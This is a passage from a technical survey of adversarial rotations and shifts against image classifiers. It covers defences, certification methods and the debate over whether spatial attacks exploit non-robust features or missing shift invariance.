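Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so a classifier might fail only because a dog's ears are missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, which kept everything in view after the transformation, and training new networks on the padded images. Grid search still reduced the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network from 91.81% to 6.55%, and that of the ImageNet network from 73.60% to 15.38%. Cropping cannot explain these failures, and the ImageNet network did even worse than without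 the canvas.

The black corners could themselves cause errors, because ordinary photographs don't have them. But even with the empty areas filled by a mirror image of the picture, grid search reduced the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network to 5.37%.

The border matters more once a network has been trained for robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations and shifts with black borders was 59.87% accurate under a grid search with black borders, but only 40.55% accurate with mirrored ones. Part of its robustness was therefore specific to the black border. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% accuracy with black borders and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

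### Training and voting

The obvious defence is data augmentation, which applies a random transformation to each training image. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which act as small shifts. Training without them lowers ImageNet accuracy under grid search from 31.42% to 16.52%. Engstrom and colleagues extended the augmentation to the full range of the attack and tried two stronger defences.

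Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training that solves the inner maximization only roughly, and it takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Training on the worst point of the full grid would take hundreds of times as long.

Voting changes only how a trained classifier makes predictions. The classifier labels several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and outputs the most common label.

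| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 96.95% | 77.33% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10 training on a wider range, and voting | 98.47% | 81.52% | 56.23% |

All these figures are accuracies under grid search. The wider range in the last row covers rotations up to 40 degrees and shifts up to 13%.

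Random augmentation almost solves the problem on MNIST but does very little on ImageNet, where it also lowers natural accuracy from 75.96% to 65.96%. Worst-of-10 training raises ImageNet accuracy under grid search by 21 percentage points and leaves natural accuracy at 76.14%. This is an unusually good tradeoff compared with adversarial training against PGD, which lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

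Voting helps only if the network already classifies images correctly under most transformations. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting raises accuracy under grid search from about 3% to 7.85%, but lowers natural accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%. For the standard MNIST network, it lowers accuracy under grid search to 18.80%.

Kanbak and colleagues had also found that the choice of training transformations matters. They gave a CIFAR-10 network one extra pass through transformed training images and measured its invariance score, which started at 1.13. The score rose to 1.78 with fooling transformations found by ManiFool and to 1.55 with random transformations of typical size. After an extra pass through the unchanged images instead, it was 1.10. After the full five passes, training on the fooling transformations had lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 0.6%.

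Adversarial training in an L∞ ball protected networks less than training them against rotations and shifts did. A later section covers this result.

### Proofs that cover every angle

A certified defence proves that the label stays the same for every transformation in a range, including those between the grid points. Having only three parameters is no longer an advantage in certification. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls the problem intrinsically much harder than certification in a norm ball, because pixel values change in a highly nonlinear way as an image turns. A verification program can work directly with the simple shape of a norm ball, whereas the rotated versions of an image form a thin curve that bends through thousands of dimensions.

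In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) presented DeepG, a system that treats each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle and encloses the resulting curve between two straight lines. DeepG samples some angles and fits one line below the sampled values and another above them. The true value could still cross a line between two samples, so DeepG computes a limit on how fast the value can change and moves the lines apart by a corresponding margin. A verification program then checks whether any image between the lines could change the label. Dividing the range of angles into smaller intervals makes the lines fit more tightly but takes more computation.

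Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote these steps to run in parallel on graphics processors. On MNIST, this cut the time per image from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds while still certifying 98% of digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65% of images for up to 10 degrees, using a network with a natural accuracy of 74%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they certified 18% for up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotations. Each rate comes from only 100 test images and covers rotation alone, without the shifts that Engstrom and colleagues combined with it.

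An image can lack a certificate even when no rotation fools the network, because the band between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces. At an interval of 6 degrees, the same MNIST network received certificates for 86% of digits instead of 98%, and looser bounds caused the entire difference.

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with one that labels many randomly transformed copies of the input and outputs the most probable label. The proof applies to this smoothed classifier. Suppose the random angles follow a bell curve around zero. If an attacker first rotates the image by 5 degrees, the curve shifts by 5 degrees but still overlaps with most of the old one, so a label with a large enough lead still wins. This argument assumes that rotating an image twice is the same as rotating it once by the total angle. As Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified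 Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, interpolation and rounding break that assumption, so a proof also has to bound the interpolation error.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, bounded the error by sampling angles densely and limiting how much the image can change between them. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The worst-of-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues kept 61.06% accuracy under a grid of rotations over the same range. The networks differ, but the gap between accuracy under a search and accuracy guaranteed by a proof is clearly large. Cohen and colleagues also reject smoothing for aviation, because they need deterministic guarantees.

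*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examined a classifier with a realistic task, telling a pilot whether the runway is visible. It modelled movements of the camera instead of movements within the picture. The network had no robustness training, and the method certified only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

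### Current vision models

The networks in the tables above date from 2019 or earlier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that rotation still causes trouble for much larger models, although the tests measure different things.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a large vision network from Meta that learned from unlabelled photographs. A simple classifier on top of it marked which object each part of an image belongs to, and scored 0.762 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the true regions. Shifting the image with wrap-around left the score at 0.760, but rotating it by 90 degrees lowered the score to 0.456, and flipping it vertically lowered it to 0.476. Interpolation blur cannot explain the drop under rotation, because a 90-degree turn maps pixels exactly onto pixels. That angle is three times the largest in the attack of Engstrom and colleagues, and the experiment did not search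 for a worst case.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) tests rotation as a possible defense against pixel noise. Rotating otherwise clean inputs lowered a vision foundation model's classification score on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, from 94.89 to 82.57. On a test of finding photographs of the same landmark, the score fell from 84.46 to 28.55. The effect of rotation evidently depends heavily on the task.

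*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) shows an ordinary label error, in which a model without special training classifies a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. The paper's regularization method, which encourages the model to rely on the same image regions before and after a transformation, corrects the label.

Researchers have mostly tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on whether they can identify the rotation itself. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed such models photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked for the angle. The models recognized upright photographs almost perfectly, but none, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably distinguish 90 from 270 degrees. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 69% of images at 90 degrees and 19% at 270. Human evaluators averaged over 97% at every angle.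 Additional training on rotated images improved accuracy at 180 degrees, but whenever accuracy rose at 90 or 270 degrees, it fell at the other.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether nine open vision-language models could predict what an image would show after a half turn, using images whose meaning can change when upside down. All nine did poorly, and they also struggled to pick out the rotated version from a set of candidates.

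These failures concern reasoning about rotation, which is a different ability from keeping a label stable when an image is rotated. A classifier perfectly invariant to rotation would give the same output at 90 and 270 degrees, so it would fail the test of Niu and colleagues. A model could also name every angle correctly and still mistake a tilted dog for a cat. None of these recent tests included a search for the worst small rotation and shift, so their scores do not show whether current models would classify images more accurately under the 775-point grid search than the networks of 2019 did.

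## The view that warps exploit non-robust features too

Smooth warps, rotations and translations all fool classifiers that do well on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the same failure under pixel noise to non-robust features. Their definitions are general enough to cover warps, although their experiments don't include any.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number. A feature might measure how furry an image looks, or add up pixel values in a pattern that means nothing to a person. For simplicity they work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and they scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

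$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

A feature that always equals the label scores 1, and a feature unrelated to the label scores 0. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

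Here inf is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If the attacker can move it by 0.3, a correlation of 0.7 remains and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 1.5, the correlation falls to −0.5, so the feature indicates the wrong class. A feature is non-robust if it is useful on unchanged images but has no guaranteed correlation left under attack.

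In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training weights features only by their correlation with the label, so it uses non-robust features as readily as robust ones. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, because relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the adversarial loss.

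Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ(x), which Ilyas and colleagues describe only as a specified set of valid perturbations. The set doesn't have to be a norm ball, and it may differ from image to image. Their thesis is narrower than the paper's title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggests. They claim that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, but a footnote allows for other causes.

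### Two experiments inside norm balls

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues relied on trained networks instead. They treated g(x), the list of numbers produced by a network's last layer before the output, as the features the network uses. The network combines these numbers into a score for each category.

To build the robustified dataset, they used a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its g values were close to those of x. They gave the resulting image x's label. Because the starting image was random, any pattern left over from it should be unrelated to that label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the g values of an ordinary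 network.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, L2 ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under PGD, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images gained some robustness even though it wasn't trained against any attack. The fragility of an ordinarily trained network therefore depends partly on its training data.

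The gap to adversarial training is still large. Part of it arises because robustified images differ from ordinary photographs. At ε = 0.25, the network kept 62.49% accuracy on unseen robustified images and about 48% on the ordinary test set. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reran the experiment with a budget of 8/255 and measured 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found signs that robustified images still contain non-robust features. The method evidently weakens these features enough to protect a network against small changes, but doesn't remove them.

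The relabelled datasets test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD on each training image with an L2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network gave it a chosen target label, then stored the altered image under that label. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. When the target labels were random, a new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with their true labels. When each class always had the next class in the list as its target, the accuracy was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal categories, the accuracies were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

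Fixed targets are a stricter test than random ones. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is robust because an attack can move it by only 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it. A new network could learn from that slight correlation, which might account for some of the 63.3%. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" but the feature is still at least 0.9, so a network that learned it would get the ordinary test images wrong.

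If the network trained with fixed targets had relied on the visible content of its images, it would have labelled every test image with the next class in the list. It did so for only 16.2% of test images and gave the true label for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead created the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the next class for 65.5% of test images and the true label for 5.8%. The useful signal therefore comes from what the attack changes in an ordinary network's features.

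Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found the same effect in five sets of medical images, using an L∞ budget of 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Because the targets were random, leaks from robust features may have contributed. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered PathMNIST images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with blur, noise and similar damage. Non-robust features thus seem to improve accuracy on data like the training data and reduce it when conditions change.

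Other researchers doubt that non-robust features are useful in a broader sense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features transfer poorly to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They describe the features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on those images. Neither result contradicts the definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label on average.

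### A mismatch between two ways of measuring change

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a normal distribution centred at yμ. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier is then

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sgn}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

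The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a high weight to directions in which the data vary little. This amounts to measuring changes by the Mahalanobis distance, which uses standard deviations instead of the raw units of an attacker's L2 budget.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the input has two coordinates. The first is centred at +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is centred at +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two centres are 2 standard deviations apart in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, so the second coordinate predicts the label better, and the formula gives it 40 times the weight. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time. But those 4 standard deviations are only 0.2 in raw units, and an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 lowers accuracy to 9.0%, so the second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature.

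Ilyas and colleagues derive a general formula for an attacker who pays a price, set by a constant C, for the size of each change. If σ₁, …, σ_d are the variances of the data along d independent directions, the attack raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, that is, when the data's metric and the attacker's metric match up to a constant factor. With C = 4, the increase is about 1.6 when both variances are 1 and about 6.5 when they are 1.6 and 0.4. The loss here measures how well the fitted distribution describes the inputs, not the error rate, and the class centres do not appear in the formula.

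Adversarial training on this problem leaves the learned centres as they are but replaces each variance σ with a larger one:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}}$$

The term 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget, at least while the budget is small. The proof uses a slightly relaxed version of the problem. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the two-coordinate example, the variances rise from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.117. The larger variance grows by only about a fifth, while the smaller becomes almost 50 times as large, and the two coordinates end up with nearly equal weights. Natural accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86.4%, while accuracy under the L2 attack rises from 9.0% to 79.3%.

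Different changes are easy for a spatial attacker. Suppose that a small movement of the image can change the first coordinate by 2 but cannot affect the second, so the first coordinate is now the fragile one. Under this attack, the ordinary classifier is still right 91.0% of the time, because it relies mostly on the second coordinate. The classifier adversarially trained in the L2 ball drops to 18.5%, because its training shifted weight to the first coordinate, which the movement reverses.

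Real warps are harder to analyse because the attacker's measure of distance changes from one image to the next. Small displacements change pixels mainly at edges, and edges are in different places in every photograph. The proofs depend on L2 distance treating all images and pixels alike, so the formulas don't carry over to warps.

The underlying idea does carry over to warps. A classifier is vulnerable if changes that are small by the attacker's measure are large by the measure the classifier learned from the data. This also suggests a reason random shifts during training help. They make the training data vary more along the directions in which a shift moves an image, so a classifier like the one above would give those directions less weight.

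### Warps as a perturbation set

To apply the definitions to spatial attacks, let 𝒯 be the set of allowed warps, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees or all smooth warps that move no pixel by more than half a pixel. The perturbation set for an image x is then

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{T}}(x) = \{\,T(x) - x \;:\; T \in \mathcal{T}\,\}$$

Adding such a difference to x gives back the warped image T(x), so the condition for a robustly useful feature becomes

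$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{T \in \mathcal{T}} y \cdot f(T(x))\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

This is the original definition with a different Δ(x). Tramèr and Boneh (2019) do nearly the same thing in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They write every adversarial example as x + r and let the plus sign stand for a more complex operation when the change is a rotation. Their analysis also starts from the observation that a feature's robustness depends on the type of perturbation.

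The warp set has little in common with a norm ball. For a uniformly grey image (ignoring the borders), it contains only the zero change, while for a finely striped image it contains very large changes. The average of two changes in a norm ball is also in the ball, but the average of two shifted copies of a photograph is a double exposure, not a shifted copy. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that no scaled, rotated and translated copy of any image in the CIFAR-10 test set fell within the usual Lp limits.

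The extended definition supports two claims about spatial attacks. The narrow claim is that they exploit the same features as norm-bounded attacks. If so, adversarial training with PGD should also protect against warps, because it discourages the model from using those features. The wide claim is that spatial attacks exploit useful features that are non-robust under warps, whether or not those features are also non-robust in a norm ball. In that case, PGD training might help against warps, have no effect or even do harm.

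Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that models more robust to PGD were also more robust to smooth warps but tended to be less robust to rotations and translations. The narrow reading may therefore hold for some spatial attacks and not for others.

### Stripes that separate the two readings

An artificial example shows that the wide reading can be true where the narrow one is false. Each image has an even number of columns and consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide on a mid-grey background of 0.5. The stripes are alternately lighter and darker than the background by a fixed amount, called the amplitude. The spatial attacker may shift the image sideways by one pixel, and the column that leaves one side reappears on the other. The norm-bounded attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

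In one dataset, the stripes have an amplitude of 0.1. Images of class +1 begin with a light stripe and images of class −1 with a dark one. The phase feature subtracts the average of the even columns from the average of the odd columns and divides by 0.2, which gives the class label. Pixel noise within the budget can reduce the amplitude to no less than 0.069, so the feature keeps the right sign and a magnitude of at least 0.69. A one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark columns, which reverses the feature's sign without reducing its magnitude.

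In another dataset, images of class +1 have stripes with an amplitude of 0.02, starting with light or dark at random, and images of class −1 are plain grey. The presence feature measures the stripes' amplitude regardless of which columns are lighter, divides it by 0.01 and subtracts 1, so it is +1 for striped images and −1 for plain ones. Shifting the image does not change it. But pixel noise of up to 0.031 can cancel the stripes exactly, or add stripes with an amplitude of 0.031 to a plain image.

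| Feature | Correlation on unchanged images | Worst case in the 8/255 ball | Worst case under a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of stripes with amplitude 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | −1 |
| Presence of stripes with amplitude 0.02 | 1 | −1.57 | 1 |

The phase feature is robust in the ball and non-robust under shifts, and the presence feature is the opposite. The example has to exclude fractional shifts, because a half-pixel shift would blur both patterns away. Stripes four pixels wide, with shifts of up to four pixels, would avoid this problem.

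A classifier that relied on phase could correctly classify every image in the 8/255 ball and still fail when the image moves by one pixel. The error would baffle a person, who sees the same striped pattern before and after the shift. Either a shift or pixel noise can reverse some features, such as the phase of stripes with an amplitude of 0.02. The narrow reading would be right about a classifier that had learned mostly such features. Finding out which features real networks learn requires experiments.

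Tramèr and Boneh prove a stronger result for a different artificial problem. One input feature, x₀, is strongly correlated with the label, while each of the others, x₁ to x_d, has a mean shifted only slightly towards it. Small L∞ noise cannot overturn x₀, but it can reverse all the slight shifts at once. If there are 10,000 weak features with a shift of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, their sum predicts the label 97.7% of the time, and moving each one by 0.04 away from the label lowers that to 2.3%. A rotation or translation instead disrupts x₀, by moving it to a position where it is hidden among the weak features. Rearranging the weak features has no effect because they are interchangeable.

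In this problem a classifier cannot do well against both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh show that its average error over the two is at least one half, minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions where x₀ can land increases. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions. They warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The stripe example does not force a classifier to choose between robustness to one attack and robustness to the other, and a classifier could avoid the phase feature if the images contained another clue.

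### Whether the wide reading is true by definition

Ilyas and his co-authors leaned towards the wide reading when critics urged researchers to look beyond small norm balls. In the same replies, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what classifiers should withstand, and added that finding other families of useful features that people cannot understand would further support their thesis.

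That reply requires the features to be both useful and incomprehensible to people. The phase of stripes with an amplitude of 0.1 is useful but perhaps not incomprehensible, since the stripes are visible and a person could learn to check which column is lighter. Warps may often exploit features of this sort, which people can see but don't use to name objects. Such features would still fit the formal definition, which doesn't mention people, but they would be weaker evidence that classifiers rely on patterns invisible to us.

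The usefulness condition raises a more serious problem, because the formal definition makes it very easy to meet. The output of any two-class classifier, +1 or −1, can itself be treated as a feature. If the classifier is accurate on ordinary images but fails under warps, this feature correlates with the label on ordinary images and loses that correlation under warps. With the accuracies that Engstrom and colleagues measured for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 92.62% on unchanged images and 2.80% under grid search, the correlation would go from 0.85 to −0.94. Every successful spatial attack on a good classifier therefore exploits a useful feature that is non-robust under warps, so the wide reading does not explain any of these attacks.

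Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows where the definition goes wrong. For a linear feature f, which adds up pixel values with weights a, the correlation that survives a norm-bounded attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness. The second is its fragility, where ‖a‖_* measures how far the attacker can push the weighted sum per unit of budget, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of that sum over the data. Goh mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label. The mixture gets its usefulness from the robust feature and its fragility from the other.

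For example, suppose r always equals the label and cannot be changed, while n is random with variance 1 and an attacker can shift it by up to 3 in either direction. The combined feature (r + n)/√2 has a correlation with the label of 0.71 on unchanged images and −1.41 under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust. But the attack changes only n, which carries no information about the label, so the attacker is exploiting a defect in the classifier.

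For pixel noise, the relabelling experiment with fixed targets rules out the idea that attacks move only useless parts such as n. If they did, the useful part r would still match the original class, so a new network would learn to connect r with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary test images. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, which is why Ilyas and colleagues say their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express.

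The same possibility is realistic for warps and has to be ruled out separately. A network might recognize a dog by its shape and also react erratically to tilted edges or black corners, which don't indicate whether the picture shows a dog. The wide reading is falsifiable only if it requires the warp itself to change a feature that predicts the target class. The direct test is to train a new network on relabelled warps.

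Crawford and colleagues offer an easier check that doesn't require a new dataset. They define "adversarial bugs" as adversarial examples that do not add or remove predictive features. To find them, they train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting values, and compare the four networks' average predictions before and after the attack. If the attack changed something predictive, these predictions should change too. On their scale, 0 means the average predictions don't change, and 1 means they differ as much between the original and altered images as between two ordinary images from the two classes.

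On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with very small L∞ budgets were bugs by this measure, while stronger attacks mostly changed predictive features. The two kinds also responded differently to random flips, crops, colour changes and small rotations. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples designed not to affect the other networks returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Crawford and colleagues applied the measure only to pixel noise, and they note that it assumes networks trained from different starting values learn similar features. The method does not depend on a norm ball, so it could also sort warps.

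### Fragile features that belong to visible objects

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features belong to the objects in the picture and are not just artefacts of a dataset. This would help explain why bending a dog's outline disturbs them. A network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose or to a cat's whiskers, small details that predict the label well but that faint noise can alter. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones, because the fragile detail is part of a larger pattern that people recognize.

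To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled images, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should predict the label. A classifier that had learned only artefacts would perform at chance.

| Images | Guessing | Trained with random targets | Trained with fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
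| ImageNet, nine categories | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover robustified test sets made with networks trained against L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. As in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, fixed targets rule out leaks from robust features, because anything the classifier learned from those features would lower its accuracy. The evidence for entanglement is therefore clear on ImageNet but slight on CIFAR-10. It also depends on robustified images containing no non-robust features other than the entangled ones, and Crawford and colleagues' findings cast doubt on that.

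Springer and colleagues found another sign that features with some robustness reflect something general about the images. They made adversarial examples by attacking networks trained with a small L2 budget of about 1/16, then tested the examples on ordinary networks. The ordinary networks gave the attacker's chosen label far more often for these examples than for examples made by attacking an ordinary network.

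Entanglement could make the same feature fragile to both kinds of attack. Whiskers, for example, are thin, high-contrast lines. Faint noise can weaken them, and moving them by half a pixel blurs them through interpolation. If networks rely heavily on details like these, norm-bounded and spatial attacks would often exploit the same features, as the narrow reading requires. But an entangled feature could also depend on where a detail lies relative to the rest of the face, which a warp changes but faint noise does not. That would fit only the wide reading. Springer and colleagues defined robustness by an L2 ball and tested no warps, so their results are compatible with both readings.

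## The view that warps expose missing invariance instead

If warps exploited the same non-robust features as pixel noise, a network that had learned mainly robust features should withstand warps better than an ordinary one. Wang and Horne, at ETH Zurich, tested this prediction in 2020 and found the opposite. Their result instead supports the view that spatial failures occur because neither a classifier's design nor its training guarantees the same output when an object moves.

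### Training on robustified images

Wang and Horne trained three kinds of network on the robustified CIFAR-10 images of Ilyas and colleagues and on the original photographs. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier. G-ResNet has rotations by 90 degrees and mirror reflections built into its filters. A spatial transformer network has an extra module that estimates an object's pose so the network can straighten the image before classifying it. They attacked the networks with the 775-point grid of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used.

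| Network | Training images | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under grid search | Correctly labelled images that survive the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 94.84% | 15.28% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Robustified | 84.75% | 9.88% | 12% |
| G-ResNet | Original | 95.72% | 19.36% | 20% |
| G-ResNet | Robustified | 85.46% | 10.78% | 13% |
| Spatial transformer | Original | 94.05% | 19.94% | 21% |
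| Spatial transformer | Robustified | 84.39% | 10.09% | 12% |

The last column divides accuracy under the grid by natural accuracy, because robustified training also lowers accuracy on unchanged photographs. The grid includes the untransformed image, so this ratio is the share of correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly under every transformation in the grid. For ResNet-50, the correction shrinks the gap from 5.4 percentage points to about 4.5.

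Models trained on original images also did better in the other comparisons. When Wang and Horne added random rotations of up to 30 degrees to training, the spatial transformer network reached 67.47% under the grid with original images and 48.64% with robustified ones. Under rotations of at most 10 degrees, ResNet-50 kept 85% of its correct labels after training on original images and 80% after training on robustified ones.

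A faulty dataset can't explain this, because the same images did protect networks against PGD. In Wang and Horne's tests, accuracy under L2 attacks rose with the proportion of robustified images for three architectures. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose under L∞ attacks, except at the full budget of 8/255.

Wang and Horne also attacked a ResNet-34 repeatedly during 100 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack makes the network mislabel. For PGD, this rate rose slightly while natural accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then levelled off. They interpreted the rise as a sign that the network had begun to use non-robust features to improve its accuracy. The success rate of spatial attacks showed no such rise, staying between 89% and 95% for the full grid and between 71% and 80%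 for rotations alone.

The flat curve is weak evidence because a rate near 90% has little room to rise, although the curve for rotations alone had more room. A network that used fragile features from the start would also produce the same curve as one with a built-in defect, and Wang and Horne say they can't draw a meaningful conclusion from the curve.

They end by guessing that spatially robust and spatially non-robust features do not exist, and write that the reason for spatial vulnerability "still remains unknown to us". The guess goes beyond what the experiment shows. Robustification selects features by their behaviour in an L2 ball, so the result shows only that features robust to small pixel changes need not be robust to rotations, which counts against the narrow reading.

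This result does not rule out the wide reading. Robustification would preserve a feature like the phase of the stripes in the earlier example, which a shift reverses but faint noise does not. A network deprived of other clues might then rely on that feature more, which would explain why spatial robustness fell. Training on relabelled warps would test this directly, but Wang and Horne failed to reproduce the published results for pixel noise and did not go on to build such a dataset.

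The evidence is incomplete even against the narrow reading. Robustified images are synthetic, and a network might become more sensitive to rotation because its training images were less like photographs. Wang and Horne could have tested this with Ilyas and colleagues' control images, but they did not include them in the spatial experiments.

### How subsampling breaks shift invariance

Wang and Horne offer no mechanism to replace non-robust features, but signal processing does, at least for shifts. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records its response at every position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, so do the responses, a property known as shift equivariance. Adding up the responses over all positions then gives a shift-invariant total, meaning one that does not depend on where the object is. Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner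 of today's convolutional networks, around this idea, and many researchers assumed that its successors were shift-invariant.

Most of them do not, because they also subsample. To save computation, a layer may keep only every second response in each direction and discard the rest. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows what goes wrong with a row of eight values:

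$$0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1$$

Max-pooling, a common way of shrinking an image, keeps the larger value of each successive pair, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first moves by one position, with the value that leaves one end returning at the other, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The total of the output doubles from 2 to 4, although the pattern in the row is the same.

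Max-pooling takes the maximum at every position, then keeps every second value. The maxima here are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and they move along with the input. The output after subsampling does not, because one position of the input selects the values in odd places and the other selects those in even places. Each further layer of subsampling doubles the shift needed before the output repeats exactly. With five such layers, as in the VGG network that Zhang examined, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to leave the result unchanged.

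Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, state when subsampling is harmless. Let r(x) be a filter's response at position x, and let the x_i be the positions the layer keeps. They call the response shiftable if the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others by interpolation with some fixed function B. Summing over all positions then gives

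$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_x \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

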